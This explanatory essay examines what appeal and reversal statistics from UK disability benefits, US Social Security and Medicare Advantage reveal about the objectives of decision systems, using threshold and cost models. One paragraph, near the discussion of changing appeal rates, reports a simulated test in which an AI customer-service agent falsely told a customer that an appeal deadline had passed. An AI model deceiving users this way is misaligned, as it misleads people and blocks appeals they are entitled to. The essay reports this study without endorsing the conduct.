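# What appeal and reversal statistics reveal about what a decision system optimizes

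## What appeal records contain and what "optimizing" means here

Appeal statistics count how often people challenge a decision about them and how often the reviewer who decides the appeal changes that decision. Benefit agencies, immigration authorities and health insurers collect these figures mostly to keep track of workload. Auditors and critics also use them to try to work out what goal an organisation's decisions serve in practice, which may differ from the goal stated in its statute or brochures.

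Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a UK benefit that helps with the extra costs of long-term disability. Between January 2021 and December 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) made 3.6 million first decisions on PIP claims after an assessment. When a dispute over one of these decisions reached a tribunal hearing, the tribunal changed the decision in the claimant's favour 65% of the time, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). This could mean that the department refuses valid claims on purpose and counts on most people to give up. It could also mean that the department decides well, and the tribunal sees a high share of mistakes because only people with strong cases appeal.

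The government and its critics cite different figures for how often Personal Independence Payment decisions are changed. When Baroness Thomas of Winchester asked in November 2026 what proportion of assessments a tribunal overturns, the government's full answer was that tribunals had overturned 3% of all first decisions (UK Parliament, *Personal Independence Payment*, 2026). On the critical side, *The cost of not getting Personal Independent Payment decisions right the first time* (2024) adds the 92,200 awards that DWP changed on its own reconsideration to the 59,400 that claimants got overturned at the appeal stage. Together these make up about one in five of the 780,000 claims in 2019/20, and the analysis classes them as decisions "not right first time".

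Both figures are calculated correctly. But the 3% figure includes approved claims in its denominator (54% of the first decisions were awards) and leaves out everything DWP changed before a hearing. The one-in-five figure treats every changed award as a bad first decision. Neither is evidence about purpose. The same ambiguity applies to private insurers in the US Medicare programme, who overturned 80.7% of appealed denials in 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives both wrong denials and missing paperwork as possible explanations.

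### The path of a case

US Social Security disability claims follow a longer path than most, and the Social Security Administration (SSA) documents it unusually well. A claimant qualifies if a physical or mental impairment prevents substantial paid work and either has lasted a year or is expected by doctors to last that long or end in death. SSA's regulations set out five stages, which claimants must go through in order. The table draws on SSA's statistical releases and *The Social Security Disability Appeals Process*, a 2014 guide by the Consortium for Citizens with Disabilities, an advocacy coalition.

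| Stage | Who decides | Kind of review | What SSA records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | State agency that SSA funds | Paper file | Approval or denial, with the reason |
| Reconsideration | The same state agency | Second look on paper | Approvals and denials |
| Hearing | Administrative law judge at SSA | Starts afresh, with new evidence | Approvals, denials, dismissals |
| Appeals Council | Appellate body inside SSA | Checks the judge's decision | Requests received, completed and pending; remands |
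| Federal court | Federal judge | Asks whether the law and substantial evidence support the denial | New cases, remands, pending cases |

The hearing is the most important stage. The judge works for SSA but decides each case with some independence, and no government lawyer argues against the claim. By then the claimant has often waited a year or more and may be sicker. Most claimants first look for a representative at this stage, and the representative gathers medical records that the state agency never had. For these reasons, the Consortium argues that a judge's award does not conflict with the earlier denial. The Consortium had a motive to make this argument, because critics were then accusing judges of approving too many claims, but its point about the procedure holds.

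SSA's *SSI Annual Statistical Report, 2025* tracks claims for Supplemental Security Income (SSI), the disability benefit for people with little income, by year of application. For applicants aged 18 to 64 who filed in 2020, state agencies made 952,437 initial medical decisions and approved 29.8%. They made 316,666 reconsideration decisions, fewer than half the number of initial medical denials, and approved 13.3%. Of the 206,856 decisions at the hearing stage or above, 45.9% were approvals. The low approval rate at reconsideration has drawn political attention. Empire Justice Center, a New York legal advocacy group, describes an April 2026 bill that would let claimants skip reconsideration, which adds eight months on average.

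Following a claim through the stages of appeal is hard because each stage keeps its own files, many of which have no filing date. SSA joins these files once a year in a process of about 200 steps that takes two to four months, and its *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026) warns that only such a joined file can give a complete picture. SSA's *Appeals Council Requests for Review FY 2025* and *National New Court Cases and Court Remand Activity FY 2025* list the cases received and completed each month, but these counts are a poor substitute because most cases completed in a given month were received in earlier months.

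A larger gap is that appeal records show almost no wrongful approvals. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, a *Texas Law Review* article on disability and immigration cases, points out that the government cannot appeal to the federal courts when a judge grants benefits, so claimants pick every case that gets there. Claimants with full awards also have no reason to appeal at the earlier stages. Many systems have no other source of data on wrongful approvals, but since fiscal year 2011 SSA's quality staff have checked a random sample of judges' approvals before any money is paid.

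### Three terms that need care

The *appeal rate* is the share of denials that claimants appeal. It was 72.9% for adult SSI claims from 2020 that were denied at reconsideration, according to SSA's *Single-Year Tables Consistent With the 2025 SSI Annual Report*. DWP's bulletin gives 7% for PIP, but that is the share of all first decisions, including awards. If only refused claimants appealed, the appeal rate would be about 15% (7 appeals for every 46 refusals). Some claimants who receive an award appeal for a higher one, so the true rate is lower.

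The *reversal rate* is the share of decided appeals in which the first decision changes in the appellant's favour. It depends on which appeals count as decided. For those same 2020 claims, SSA also reports a success rate beyond reconsideration of 37.9%, compared with the 45.9% above. The two tables differ somewhat in coverage and date, but the second figure is lower partly because it counts dismissals as denials, including appeals that were filed late or whose claimant missed the hearing. Pending appeals also distort the rate. SSA generally finishes approvals faster than denials, so the success rate for a recent group of claims will later fall. In Britain, the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports 63% more open social security and child support cases at the end of June 2026 than a year earlier.

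A *remand* is a reviewer's order to decide the case again. A federal judge who finds a legal error or too little evidence in a disability denial typically remands the case, and very rarely awards benefits directly. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that SSA's judges eventually granted benefits to 66% of claimants who won a court remand. Counting remands as wins therefore includes many people who never received benefits.

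### The effective objective

A system's *effective objective* is the goal it behaves as if it were pursuing, whatever its stated goal. Here, a system "optimizes" a goal if its decisions look like the ones that would best serve that goal.

SSA's hearings show why a system's effective objective can differ from its stated goal, and why suspicion alone is weak evidence that it does. The stated goal is an accurate decision on each claim. In fiscal year 2007 SSA also asked each judge to complete 500 to 700 cases a year, and some critics alleged that judges were meeting the target by approving more claims. If the critics had been right, the effective objective would have been closer to clearing the backlog. The Consortium for Citizens with Disabilities replies that judges' approval rates fell by fourteen percentage points between 2007 and 2013. That is weak evidence, because approval rates were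 falling at every stage and something other than the target may have lowered them. The Consortium's better evidence is a 2013 study by Harold Krent and Scott Morris, who examined whether judges complete more cases by approving more claims and found no general support for the idea.

### The threshold model

A small piece of decision theory makes the idea precise. Suppose a decision maker puts the probability that a claim is valid at *p*, where "valid" means that the claim meets the governing rule. Let CA be the cost the decision maker assigns to a wrongful approval and CD the cost of a wrongful denial, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Approving turns out to be a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × CA. Denying has an expected cost of *p* × CD. Approval is the cheaper choice when

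(1 − *p*) × CA < *p* × CD,

which rearranges to

*p* > *t*, where *t* = CA / (CA + CD).

The threshold *t* is how sure the decision maker must be before approving, so a higher *t* means a stricter standard. The *error-cost ratio*, CA/CD, equals *t*/(1 − *t*).

If *t* = 0.8, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, so the system treats a wrongful approval as four times as bad as a wrongful denial. Suppose a claim has a 75% chance of being valid. With CA = 4 and CD = 1, approving it has an expected loss of 0.25 × 4 = 1, and denying it has an expected loss of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The system therefore denies every such claim, even though three out of four of those claimants qualify, and it makes no reasoning error in doing so. The ratio rises steeply as the threshold approaches 1. It is nine to one at a threshold of 0.9 and nineteen to one at 0.95.

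Stated objectives often contain a threshold of their own. An SSA judge must decide on a preponderance of the evidence, which lawyers usually take to mean "more likely than not". That puts *t* at 0.5 and makes the two errors equally bad. If a hearing office behaved as though its threshold were 0.8, the distance between the two numbers would measure how far its effective objective had drifted from the official one. (Auditors rarely observe *p*, so estimating *t* from real decisions takes statistical work.)

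CA and CD are weights that the decisions imply, and they need not match the harm that errors actually do. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* cites an estimate that wrongful disability approvals from 2005 to 2014 will eventually cost the US Treasury $72 billion. It compares this loss with the harm to a disabled claimant for whom the decision is a matter of life and death, and concedes that nobody can measure the two on one scale. An auditor can identify the effective objective without solving that problem, by finding the ratio of CA to CD that would produce the decisions in the file.

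The weights can also depend on who pays for a mistake. *The cost of not getting Personal Independent Payment decisions right the first time* estimates that DWP may have spent £23–29 million on processing the 2019/20 cases that ended in a successful appeal. An office that counted only such costs would give weight to a wrongful denial only if the claimant appealed. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants appealed, the office would give no weight to nine-tenths of its wrongful denials.

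### What else produces the same denials

A high threshold is one explanation for a large number of wrongful denials, but at least three others don't involve how the system weights errors.

A *mistaken belief* about cases can produce the same decisions as strictness. An office might regard both errors as equally bad, so that *t* = 0.5, but always estimate *p* at five-eighths of its true value. A claim then needs a true probability of 0.8 to reach the office's bar of 0.5, so the office denies the same claims as a well-informed office with a ratio of four to one. Such beliefs can easily arise. One SSA judge told the *Texas Law Review* researchers, "We know which doctors are trustworthy and which ones aren't", and added that judges could not put this in a decision. Discounting those doctors' letters makes decisions more accurate if the judge is right, but causes valid claims to fail if the judge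 is wrong. Better information would correct the mistaken office's decisions but would not change the strict office's.

*Inconsistency* is random variation in decisions on cases of equal merit. SSA's judges spend about two and a half hours on each case, which includes hundreds of pages of medical records, so some variation is expected. Suppose a judge with a threshold of 0.5 misjudges *p* by up to 0.2 in either direction. That judge will sometimes refuse a claim at 0.65 and sometimes approve one at 0.35. The claimant approved at 0.35 does not appeal, so a judge who is only inconsistent can look harsh in the appeal records.

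Decisions also reflect *rules imposed from outside*. Among the applicants aged 18 to 64 who filed for SSI in 2020, 73,714 met the medical standard but got no benefit because they failed a nonmedical test. The most common nonmedical reason for a denial is excess income. Congress chose to limit SSI to people with little income, so denials under that limit don't show how SSA weighs errors. A rule can also come from higher up in the same agency. DWP automatically refuses PIP claimants who miss the deadline for returning a form, and after it changed the time allowed, such refusals led to a spike in successful reconsiderations in July 2021. The department chose this rule, and its case managers had to apply it. An auditor therefore has to specify whether the objective in question is the individual official's, the office's or the whole programme's.

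### Why no intentions are needed

The formula does not depend on what anyone wants. SSA had about 1,400 judges in some 160 hearing offices when the *Texas Law Review* article appeared, and perhaps none of them has ever thought of a number like 0.8. Their combined decisions can still follow a threshold, which might come from training, caseload or fear of criticism for approving too much. A contractor's threshold might come from its contract, if the client checks approvals and ignores denials. In software, the threshold may be written in the code. The programmer may have chosen 0.8 after weighing both errors carefully, or copied it from an older product. If the program's scores are accurate probabilities, the error-cost ratio is four to one either way.

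The description is useful if it predicts the system's decisions. Someone who has worked out a system's threshold from last year's claims should be able to predict which of this year's claims it will refuse, and to notice when the threshold changes. The accusation that DWP refuses valid claims on purpose goes further, because it is about what people in the department know and intend. Supporting it would require a different kind of evidence, such as internal instructions, targets or emails.

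## Stating the rival explanations and what each predicts

People often treat a high reversal rate as proof that the original denials were wrong. The trade publication Healthcare Dive does this with Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run. It infers from the high reversal rate that the insurers should have approved the care at the start. According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers drew a similar conclusion in a letter to the insurer Cigna. Rodgers cited a reversal rate of about 80% and argued that, if Cigna's commercial plans had a similar rate, policyholders were paying for care that their insurance should cover.

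They may be right, but the number can't show it. Suppose two offices each deny 400 of 1,000 claims, and 10 of those denials are wrong in Office A and 200 in Office B. In each office, ten people appeal, eight of them with valid claims, and the reviewer decides every appeal correctly. Both offices have a denial rate of 40%, an appeal rate of 2.5% and a reversal rate of 80%, even though 80% of the people wrongly denied in Office A appealed, compared with 4% in Office B.

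What matters is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under explanation 1 / probability under explanation 2).

Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that an insurer is denying claims to save money or because doctors are forgetting to send records. If a reversal rate of 80% has a probability of 0.6 under either explanation, observing it leaves the odds at one to one. The auditor then learns that most of the winning appeals contained new medical records. If that has a probability of 0.8 under the missing-records explanation and 0.2 under cost saving, the odds become four to one in favour of missing records.

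Before opening the file, the auditor should settle on the rival explanations and at least the direction of each one's prediction. Otherwise almost any result can confirm a suspicion. For example, a critic who takes a high reversal rate as a sign of bad denials could take a low rate as a sign that reviewers rubber-stamp the denials.

### Six explanations

The table gives six explanations of a high reversal rate and what follows from each. A real system may well fit several of them at once.

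| Explanation | Denial rate | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Usual reasons for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate decisions, strong selection | Close to the share of claims that fail the rule | Low, and mostly strong cases | High, but falls if more people appeal | Scattered close calls and one-off mistakes |
| Deliberately high bar | Above the share of claims that fail the rule | Higher, since more refused people have good cases | High, and falls less if more people appeal | Reviewer applies a lower bar to the same evidence |
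| Cost saving that counts on few appeals | High for expensive claims and for people unlikely to appeal | Low, and the system may discourage appeals | High, often because the system gives in early | No new evidence, and little defence of the denial |
| Speed targets | Rises near deadlines if denying is quicker, falls if approving is quicker | Rises after a rush, if rushing causes wrongful denials | Higher for rushed decisions | Overlooked evidence and skipped steps |
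| Missing documents, supplied only on appeal | High where the rule demands a lot of paperwork | Higher for people with a representative or a helpful doctor | High with new evidence, low without it | Records that the first decision maker never had |
| Mismatched billing rules | High for particular services at particular insurers | Low for cheap services | High once the provider corrects the claim | Wrong code or wrong insurer |

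Every row predicts a high reversal rate, so the auditor has to look at the other columns, and at how the reversal rate varies.

Selection almost certainly plays some part in health insurance. Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, found that physicians contest a denial more often when more money is at stake and when they are more likely to collect it. The comparison between markets in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) also fits badly with the idea that a reversal rate measures harshness. (Prior authorization is the insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient gets it.) KFF looked at the largest insurers' standard requests in 2025:

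| Market | Denied | Reversed, of those appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act Marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The market with the fewest denials had the most reversals. Selection could explain this, but so could the appeal procedure. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this makes plans check their denials more closely at the first appeal. The other two markets have no such automatic review.

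An insurer may deliberately set a high bar to deter fraud rather than to avoid paying valid claims, so an outside reviewer who finds such a bar still can't tell which motive explains it. Bourgeon and Picard (2014), in *Fraudulent claims and nitpicky insurers*, model an insurer that looks for reasons to reduce payment whenever it audits a claim. This makes an audit worth the expense even when the claim is honest, which strengthens the insurer's auditing and reduces fraud. They conclude that some nitpicking is good for society when fraud is a concern.

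Good evidence from US disability claims supports the missing-documents explanation. Most claimants find a representative late, partly because of how representatives are paid. They receive 25% of the claimant's back payments, up to $6,000 in the period that *Legal Representation in Disability Claims* covers, and nothing if the claim fails, so the first stage, where award rates are low, is unattractive to them. The study isolated the effect of earlier representation by using differences between places and years in disability law firms' share of the appeals market. Early representation led to more awards at the first decision and fewer appeals, with no detectable change in who eventually received benefits. It also cut total processing time by nearly a year.

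We would expect more approvals for represented claimants if representatives were supplying records earlier. But an agency trying to save money might also approve more of these claimants, because they are more likely to appeal. The second explanation is less plausible here, since the state agencies that make first decisions don't pay the federal benefits. It would be a serious rival explanation for a private insurer.

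Software has its own version of the missing-documents problem. A program decides on a fixed set of facts, such as income and past debts, and can make the best possible use of them while still getting a particular person wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) calls facts from outside that set "overruling evidence" and recommends that people have the right to submit it. A reversal on such evidence doesn't show that the program mishandled the facts it had. (It may show that the designers chose too few facts.)

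*Fragmented Insurance and Billing Frictions* (League, Shepard and Wagner, 2026) uses Massachusetts claims from 2013 to 2020 to trace some denials to mismatched billing rules. These are claims for payment after treatment, so the findings may not carry over to prior authorization. Some insurers nearly always refuse to pay separately for a routine service such as a blood draw, while others rarely refuse, and providers often bill them all the same way. As a result, 28% of denials were for services that the insurer denied more than 80% of the time. The denial rate also rose by about five percentage points when patients switched insurers, largely because providers sent claims to the old insurer. Such denials result from poor coordination, so they are weak evidence of how an insurer weighs wrongful denials against wrongful approvals.

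### What a pure cost-saver would do

The cost-saving explanation makes the most precise predictions of the six, because they follow from simple arithmetic. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, described the logic to ProPublica as "deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal". He was speculating about an insurer's reasoning and had not worked on the system in question, but a Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal its denials.

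Let *c* be the cost of paying a claim, *a* the chance that the claimant appeals a denial, *r* the chance that an appeal succeeds, and *k* the cost of handling an appeal.

1. Approving the claim costs *c*.
2. If the system denies the claim and the claimant doesn't appeal, which has probability 1 − *a*, the system pays nothing.
3. If the claimant appeals, the system pays *k* to handle the appeal, and with probability *r* it also has to pay the claim. The expected cost of an appeal is *k* + *rc*.
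4. The expected cost of denying is therefore *a*(*k* + *rc*), and a pure cost-saver denies whenever this is less than *c*.

With invented figures of *c* = 10,000, *a* = 0.2, *r* = 0.9 and *k* = 500, denying a claim costs an average of 0.2 × (500 + 9,000) = 1,900, compared with 10,000 for approving it, even though nine out of ten appeals succeed. If everyone appealed, denial would cost 9,500 and still be cheaper. With one claimant in five appealing, approval would be cheaper only if handling each appeal cost more than 41,000.

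The claim's validity matters in this calculation only if it affects *r*, so a pure cost-saver facing these figures would deny every claim. But the large insurers in KFF's data approved between 82% and 88% of standard requests, depending on the market, so their decisions must depend on something besides the immediate cost.

The formula also predicts which claims a system that only minimized cost would pay. With the same *a*, *r* and *k*, approving is cheaper than denying only for claims below about 122, where the expected handling cost exceeds the saving from denial. Such a system should therefore deny mostly expensive claims. League and colleagues found instead that denial rates dropped sharply as the price of a procedure rose.

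One reply is that the formula leaves out the cost of making the denial. Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that a nurse and a doctor would normally review a claim before the company refused it, which could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay small bills. Cigna then introduced PXDX, a system that flags claims where the test doesn't match a list of accepted diagnoses. Company doctors signed the resulting denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each over two months in 2022. *Health Insurance Claim Denials* (Horný and Hoagland, 2026) argues that automation in general has made it much cheaper to deny claims that the insurer will eventually have to pay. This might explain why an insurer trying to save money would deny cheap claims, but not why it would approve expensive ones.

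### Adding a penalty for wrongful denials

The missing consideration might be fines, lawsuits, lost customers or the staff's own conscience. Let *L* be the loss that the system attaches to a wrongful denial, and let *p* again be the probability that the claim is valid. Denying now costs *a*(*k* + *rc*) + *pL*. The system approves when this is more than *c*, which rearranges to

*p* > [*c* − *a*(*k* + *rc*)] / *L*.

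The right-hand side is the system's approval bar, which rises as *a* falls because refusing people who rarely appeal costs less. If *L* is 12,000 and the other figures stay the same, the bar is 0.44 in a group where half of refused claimants appeal, 0.68 where a fifth do and 0.79 where one in twenty does. The system would approve a claim with a 70% chance of being valid in the first two groups but refuse it in the third.

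Treating *r* as fixed is a simplification, since valid claims should win more often on appeal. If *r* equals *p* instead, the bar becomes (*c* − *ak*) / (*L* + *ac*), which gives 0.57, 0.71 and 0.80 for the same three groups, so the bar still rises as appeals become rarer.

An accuracy-seeker's bar doesn't change with the appeal rate, *a*, because the threshold derived earlier, CA / (CA + CD), doesn't depend on it. Some accuracy-seekers might care only about the mistakes that remain after appeals. Their bar would move in the opposite direction, falling where few people appeal, because a wrongful denial is more likely to stand there. If they regard both errors as equally bad and valid claims always win on appeal, the bar is 1 / (2 − *a*), which is 0.67 where half of refused claimants appeal and 0.51 where one in twenty does.

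This makes the response to *a* the prediction that best distinguishes the cost-saving explanation from the others, though it doesn't separate all six. An office with a deliberately high bar might apply it equally to everyone, just as an accurate office would apply its lower bar. An office with a speed target might approve more claims from people likely to appeal if its own staff handle the appeals, because *k* then includes their time.

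There is decent evidence that insurers respond to *L*. Some US states let policyholders sue for "bad faith" when an insurer handles a claim unreasonably, with damages beyond the money originally owed. *Does the Threat of Insurer Liability for "Bad Faith" Affect Insurance Settlements?* (Asmat and Tennyson, 2014) compared car insurance claims from 1972 to 1997 across states that adopted this liability at different times, and found that it raised settlements and made underpayment less likely. *The Effect of Bad-Faith Laws on First-Party Insurance Claims Decisions*, which examined claims involving uninsured and underinsured drivers, also found higher payments where policyholders could sue for bad faith.

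These laws may have changed *a* as well as *L*. *Tort Liability and Settlement Failure* (Asmat and Tennyson, 2016) estimates that the likelihood of a trial rose by over 20% for an average claim. Larger possible damages give policyholders a reason to contest a claim decision, so the studies don't show that the penalty alone raised payments. Still, an insurer that had always paid what it owed would have had no underpayment to correct.

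In an Academy of Management article, Jeffrey Pfeffer of Stanford University applies the same reasoning to US employer health plans. Federal law limits recovery for a wrongful denial to the money the insurer should have paid, even if the patient dies. Pfeffer argues that this makes denial the "base case". The law keeps *L* small in the formula. His argument is plausible, but testing it would require comparable plans with and without the limit.

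### Changing the chance of appeal without changing merit

To test the prediction about *a*, an auditor needs something that changes the likelihood of an appeal without changing the merit of the claim. Comparing rich and poor claimants doesn't isolate that effect. The Scholars Strategy Network reports that patients earning $25,000 a year are nine percentage points less likely to appeal a denial than those earning $100,000, so a cost-saver could deny the poorer patients' claims at lower cost. But poorer patients may also have different illnesses, less complete records and different insurance, any of which could explain a higher denial rate.

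A change in procedure provides a better test. From 1999 to 2019, according to the Empire Justice Center, SSA let claimants in some states, including New York, skip reconsideration and go straight from a first denial to a hearing. It then restored the step. Neither change affected how ill anyone was, but both affected how much persistence an appeal required. An auditor could compare first decisions in these states with those elsewhere, before and after 2019.

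Even this test would be imperfect. Restoring reconsideration gave the state agencies more work, and they have little reason to behave like the cost-saver in the formula because they don't pay the benefits. A private insurer would be a better subject. A regulator could, for instance, introduce a one-page appeal form for a randomly chosen half of an insurer's plans and announce which half, since the insurer can't adjust its bar to a difference it doesn't know about. The auditor should compare approval rates at the first decision rather than reversal rates, because the simpler form would also bring in weaker appeals.

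The change in *a* also has to come from outside the system. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test in which the AI model Claude Sonnet 5 acted as an insurer's customer service agent. When a customer asked how to appeal the denial of an MRI scan, the model falsely replied that the deadline had passed. The test was a simulation, and the paper labels this condition "instructed", so the result doesn't show how often deployed systems do this. But if a deployed system did this, it would lower its own appeal rate, and an auditor who treated that rate as an outside influence would get the causation backwards.

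### Can results reveal a purpose?

Critics of institutions often skip these steps and quote the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". It comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. In a 2001 lecture, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), Beer called the slogan "a better starting point in seeking understanding" than assumptions about anyone's good intentions. He thought that observers attribute a purpose to a system rather than simply read it off. In a passage that Quality Digest quotes, he says a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions". A purpose imputed this way is close to the idea of an effective objective.

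Some later versions are much stronger. Anil Dash's *Systems* (2024) recommends assuming from the start that a system's results are precisely what its designers wanted. Taken literally, this would mean DWP wants to lose 65% of its tribunal hearings.

In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander objected that the slogan is obviously false in ordinary cases. A cancer hospital's purpose is to cure as many patients as it can, even if it cures only two-thirds of them because cancer is hard to cure. New York's buses emit a lot of carbon dioxide, but as a side effect of carrying passengers. Many readers replied that the slogan means something milder, that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, another purpose may matter more. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander agrees that this is worth considering but thinks the slogan wrongly presents it as the only possibility.

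Alexander tests a supposed purpose by asking whether it predicts behaviour. The hospital would probably adopt a cheap policy that raised its cure rate, and it would sack anyone who proposed bringing the rate back down to 66%. We would expect both reactions from a hospital trying to cure as many patients as possible, but not from one trying to cure 66%.

In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes ...*, Aashish Reddy concedes the hospital example but defends the slogan for organisations whose own incentives cause the bad results. Such an organisation could get different results by changing how it rewards people, but a hospital can't cure an incurable cancer that way. Reddy also argues that only people have goals. An institution's founders, leaders and staff often want different things, so its purpose can't simply be what "it" intends. Alexander uses "goal" and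 "purpose" as synonyms, and would say that bad incentives are stopping the institution from achieving its goal.

Much of this disagreement is about a word. They are closer on method than they seem, because Reddy infers a system's purpose from how it works, including how its behaviour would change under different conditions. Changing the chance of appeal is one way to test that.

Another commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested asking whether a system would happily switch if it could have the good effect without the bad one. An auditor could test an insurer this way by offering it free software that finds missing records before a denial goes out. An insurer that wanted accurate decisions would accept, while one that profited from unappealed denials would have a reason to refuse. Alexander likes the test but points out that people within an organisation may answer differently. For example,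 a charity's board might gladly stop paying its chief executive, but the chief executive might not want that.

ProPublica reports that Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list in 2014. According to a company presentation, the change would lead to over 17,800 more denials a year, savings of about $2.4 million and "a negative customer experience". Cigna went ahead, so it foresaw the harm to customers and accepted it. But Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, says its purpose was to stop payment for unneeded or harmful care, while two former Cigna doctors call the system unfair to patients. The predicted savings can't show who is right, because refusing a test saves the same amount whether or not the patient needed it.

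## Counting the cases and bounding the errors that nobody appealed

To compare these explanations, an auditor needs one row of data for each request, covering it from filing to final outcome. The row should record the service or benefit, the amount at stake, the first decision and the reason for it, whether anyone appealed, whether the appeal brought new evidence, and what each reviewer decided. Published statistics are totals of these rows and usually omit most of the columns.

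For Medicare Advantage, KFF builds its totals from records that insurers file with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. The 2024 figures look like this (the last four counts follow from KFF's percentages):

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Approved in full | 48.7 million | 92.3% of requests |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
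| Denied and never appealed | about 3.6 million | 88.5% of denials |
| Denied and appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Reversed in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |
| Upheld | about 90,000 | 19.3% of appeals |

The reversal rate of 80.7% describes only the 470,000 appealed cases. Nobody reviewed the other 3.6 million denials.

### Traps in the count

KFF counts a partial approval as a denial, for example when an insurer authorises 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. Partial approvals made up 27% of denials in 2024. KFF also counts a partial reversal as a reversal, so an appeal that raises the number of sessions from 10 to 11 counts the same as one that turns a full denial into approval for all 14. An auditor with the individual case records can avoid this by recording how much the patient asked for, how much the first decision granted and how much the patient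 finally got.

A remanded case's row should stay open until someone decides the case again. Giving the new decision its own row would count one claimant twice.

Withdrawn requests can also hide denials. KFF leaves out requests that were withdrawn or dismissed, which is reasonable if people withdraw for their own reasons. But suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and intends to refuse 150 of them. If its staff persuade the doctors behind 75 of those to withdraw, the published denial rate falls from 15% to about 8%, even though the same number of patients get treatment.

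Resubmissions can hide reversals and inflate the number of denials. A doctor whose request is denied may send a corrected version instead of appealing. If the insurer approves it, the totals show an unappealed denial and a separate approval, even though the patient got the treatment. Duplicate bills add denials that harm nobody. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog, started with 270,378 payment denials that insurers issued in one week of June 2019. After checking a sample, the office estimated that only 160,378 belonged in the study. The rest included exact duplicates, bills that doctors sent only for the record, and "denials" that a computer system issued as a routine step before paying the same claim under Medicaid. At the insurer with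 the most payment denials, more than half were excluded. Almost all the prior authorization denials stayed in the study (12,273 of 12,452).

A reversal rate can be almost meaningless without the counts behind it. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H2246 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics*, an insurer's report on one Medicare contract, gives a rate of 88%, based on seven reversals in eight appeals. One fewer reversal would have made it 75%. In West Virginia, Acentra Health's *CMS Prior Authorization Metrics Report* lists 33,037 standard requests, eight denials and no appeals, and puts a dash where the reversal rate would go. But KFF points out that an insurer reporting 0% doesn't have to disclose whether all its appeals failed or it had none.

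Averages over unlike services cause trouble too. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorization for only a few services. KFF gives the results of first-level appeals in fiscal year 2022:

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
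| All three | 6.4% | 28.7% |

The 28.7% average is a poor guide to equipment denials because so few of them are appealed. If equipment suppliers appealed as often as ambulance companies and kept winning 63.9% of the time, the average would rise without any change in the initial decisions.

The denial rate has a similar weakness, since it depends on how often an insurer requires approval. In 2024 UnitedHealth and Elevance each issued about 13 denials per 100 members, but UnitedHealth's denial rate was 12.8% and Elevance's was 4.2%. The rates differed because Elevance's plans handled 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth's handled 1.0. An insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring approval for routine services that it always grants.

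### Why the 2025 figures differ from the 2024 ones

A federal rule now makes insurers in several public programmes publish their own figures. The first reports, covering 2025, were due by 31 March 2026. KFF collected them, and for Medicare Advantage they look quite different from the older series:

| | Older series, 2024 | Federal rule, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | 7.7% | 12% |
| Reversed, of those appealed | 80.7% | 67% |
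| Insurers | All | The six largest, with 69% of members |
| Requests | Standard and urgent | Standard only |
| Averaging | Every request counts equally | Rates weighted by number of members |
| Appeals | To the insurer | All levels, including outside review |

The two columns don't establish a trend, because the change in averaging alone could move the denial rate a good deal. If UnitedHealth and Elevance had the same number of members, averaging their 2024 denial rates would give 8.5%. Pooling their requests would give just over 6%, because Elevance handles three times as many requests and denies few of them. Weighting by members rather than requests therefore tends to raise the result.

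Leaving out urgent requests explains little of the increase, because insurers denied 10% of those in 2025, still well above 7.7%. Some of the increase may be real. UnitedHealth's own rate rose from 12.8% to 17% and Elevance's from 4.2% to 5%, and averaging across insurers can't explain those changes. But the 2025 rates for both companies cover only standard requests, which they denied more often than urgent ones, so they aren't fully comparable with the earlier rates.

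The overall reversal rate also depends on how insurers are averaged. At Kaiser, members and their doctors appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024, and the insurer reversed 51% of those. Pooling all appeals gives Kaiser little weight because it had so few, while weighting insurers by membership gives its low reversal rate much more.

How appeal levels are counted could also matter, because an outside reviewer automatically reviews denials that the insurer upholds. If the insurer grants 80 of 100 appeals and the outside reviewer grants one of the other 20, the reversal rate is 81% when counted by case, but 67.5% (81 of 120) when each review is counted separately. The second figure is close to the published 67%, but this may be a coincidence. CMS's instruction to combine all levels seems to have appeared only in early 2026, and KFF doesn't establish how each insurer applied it.

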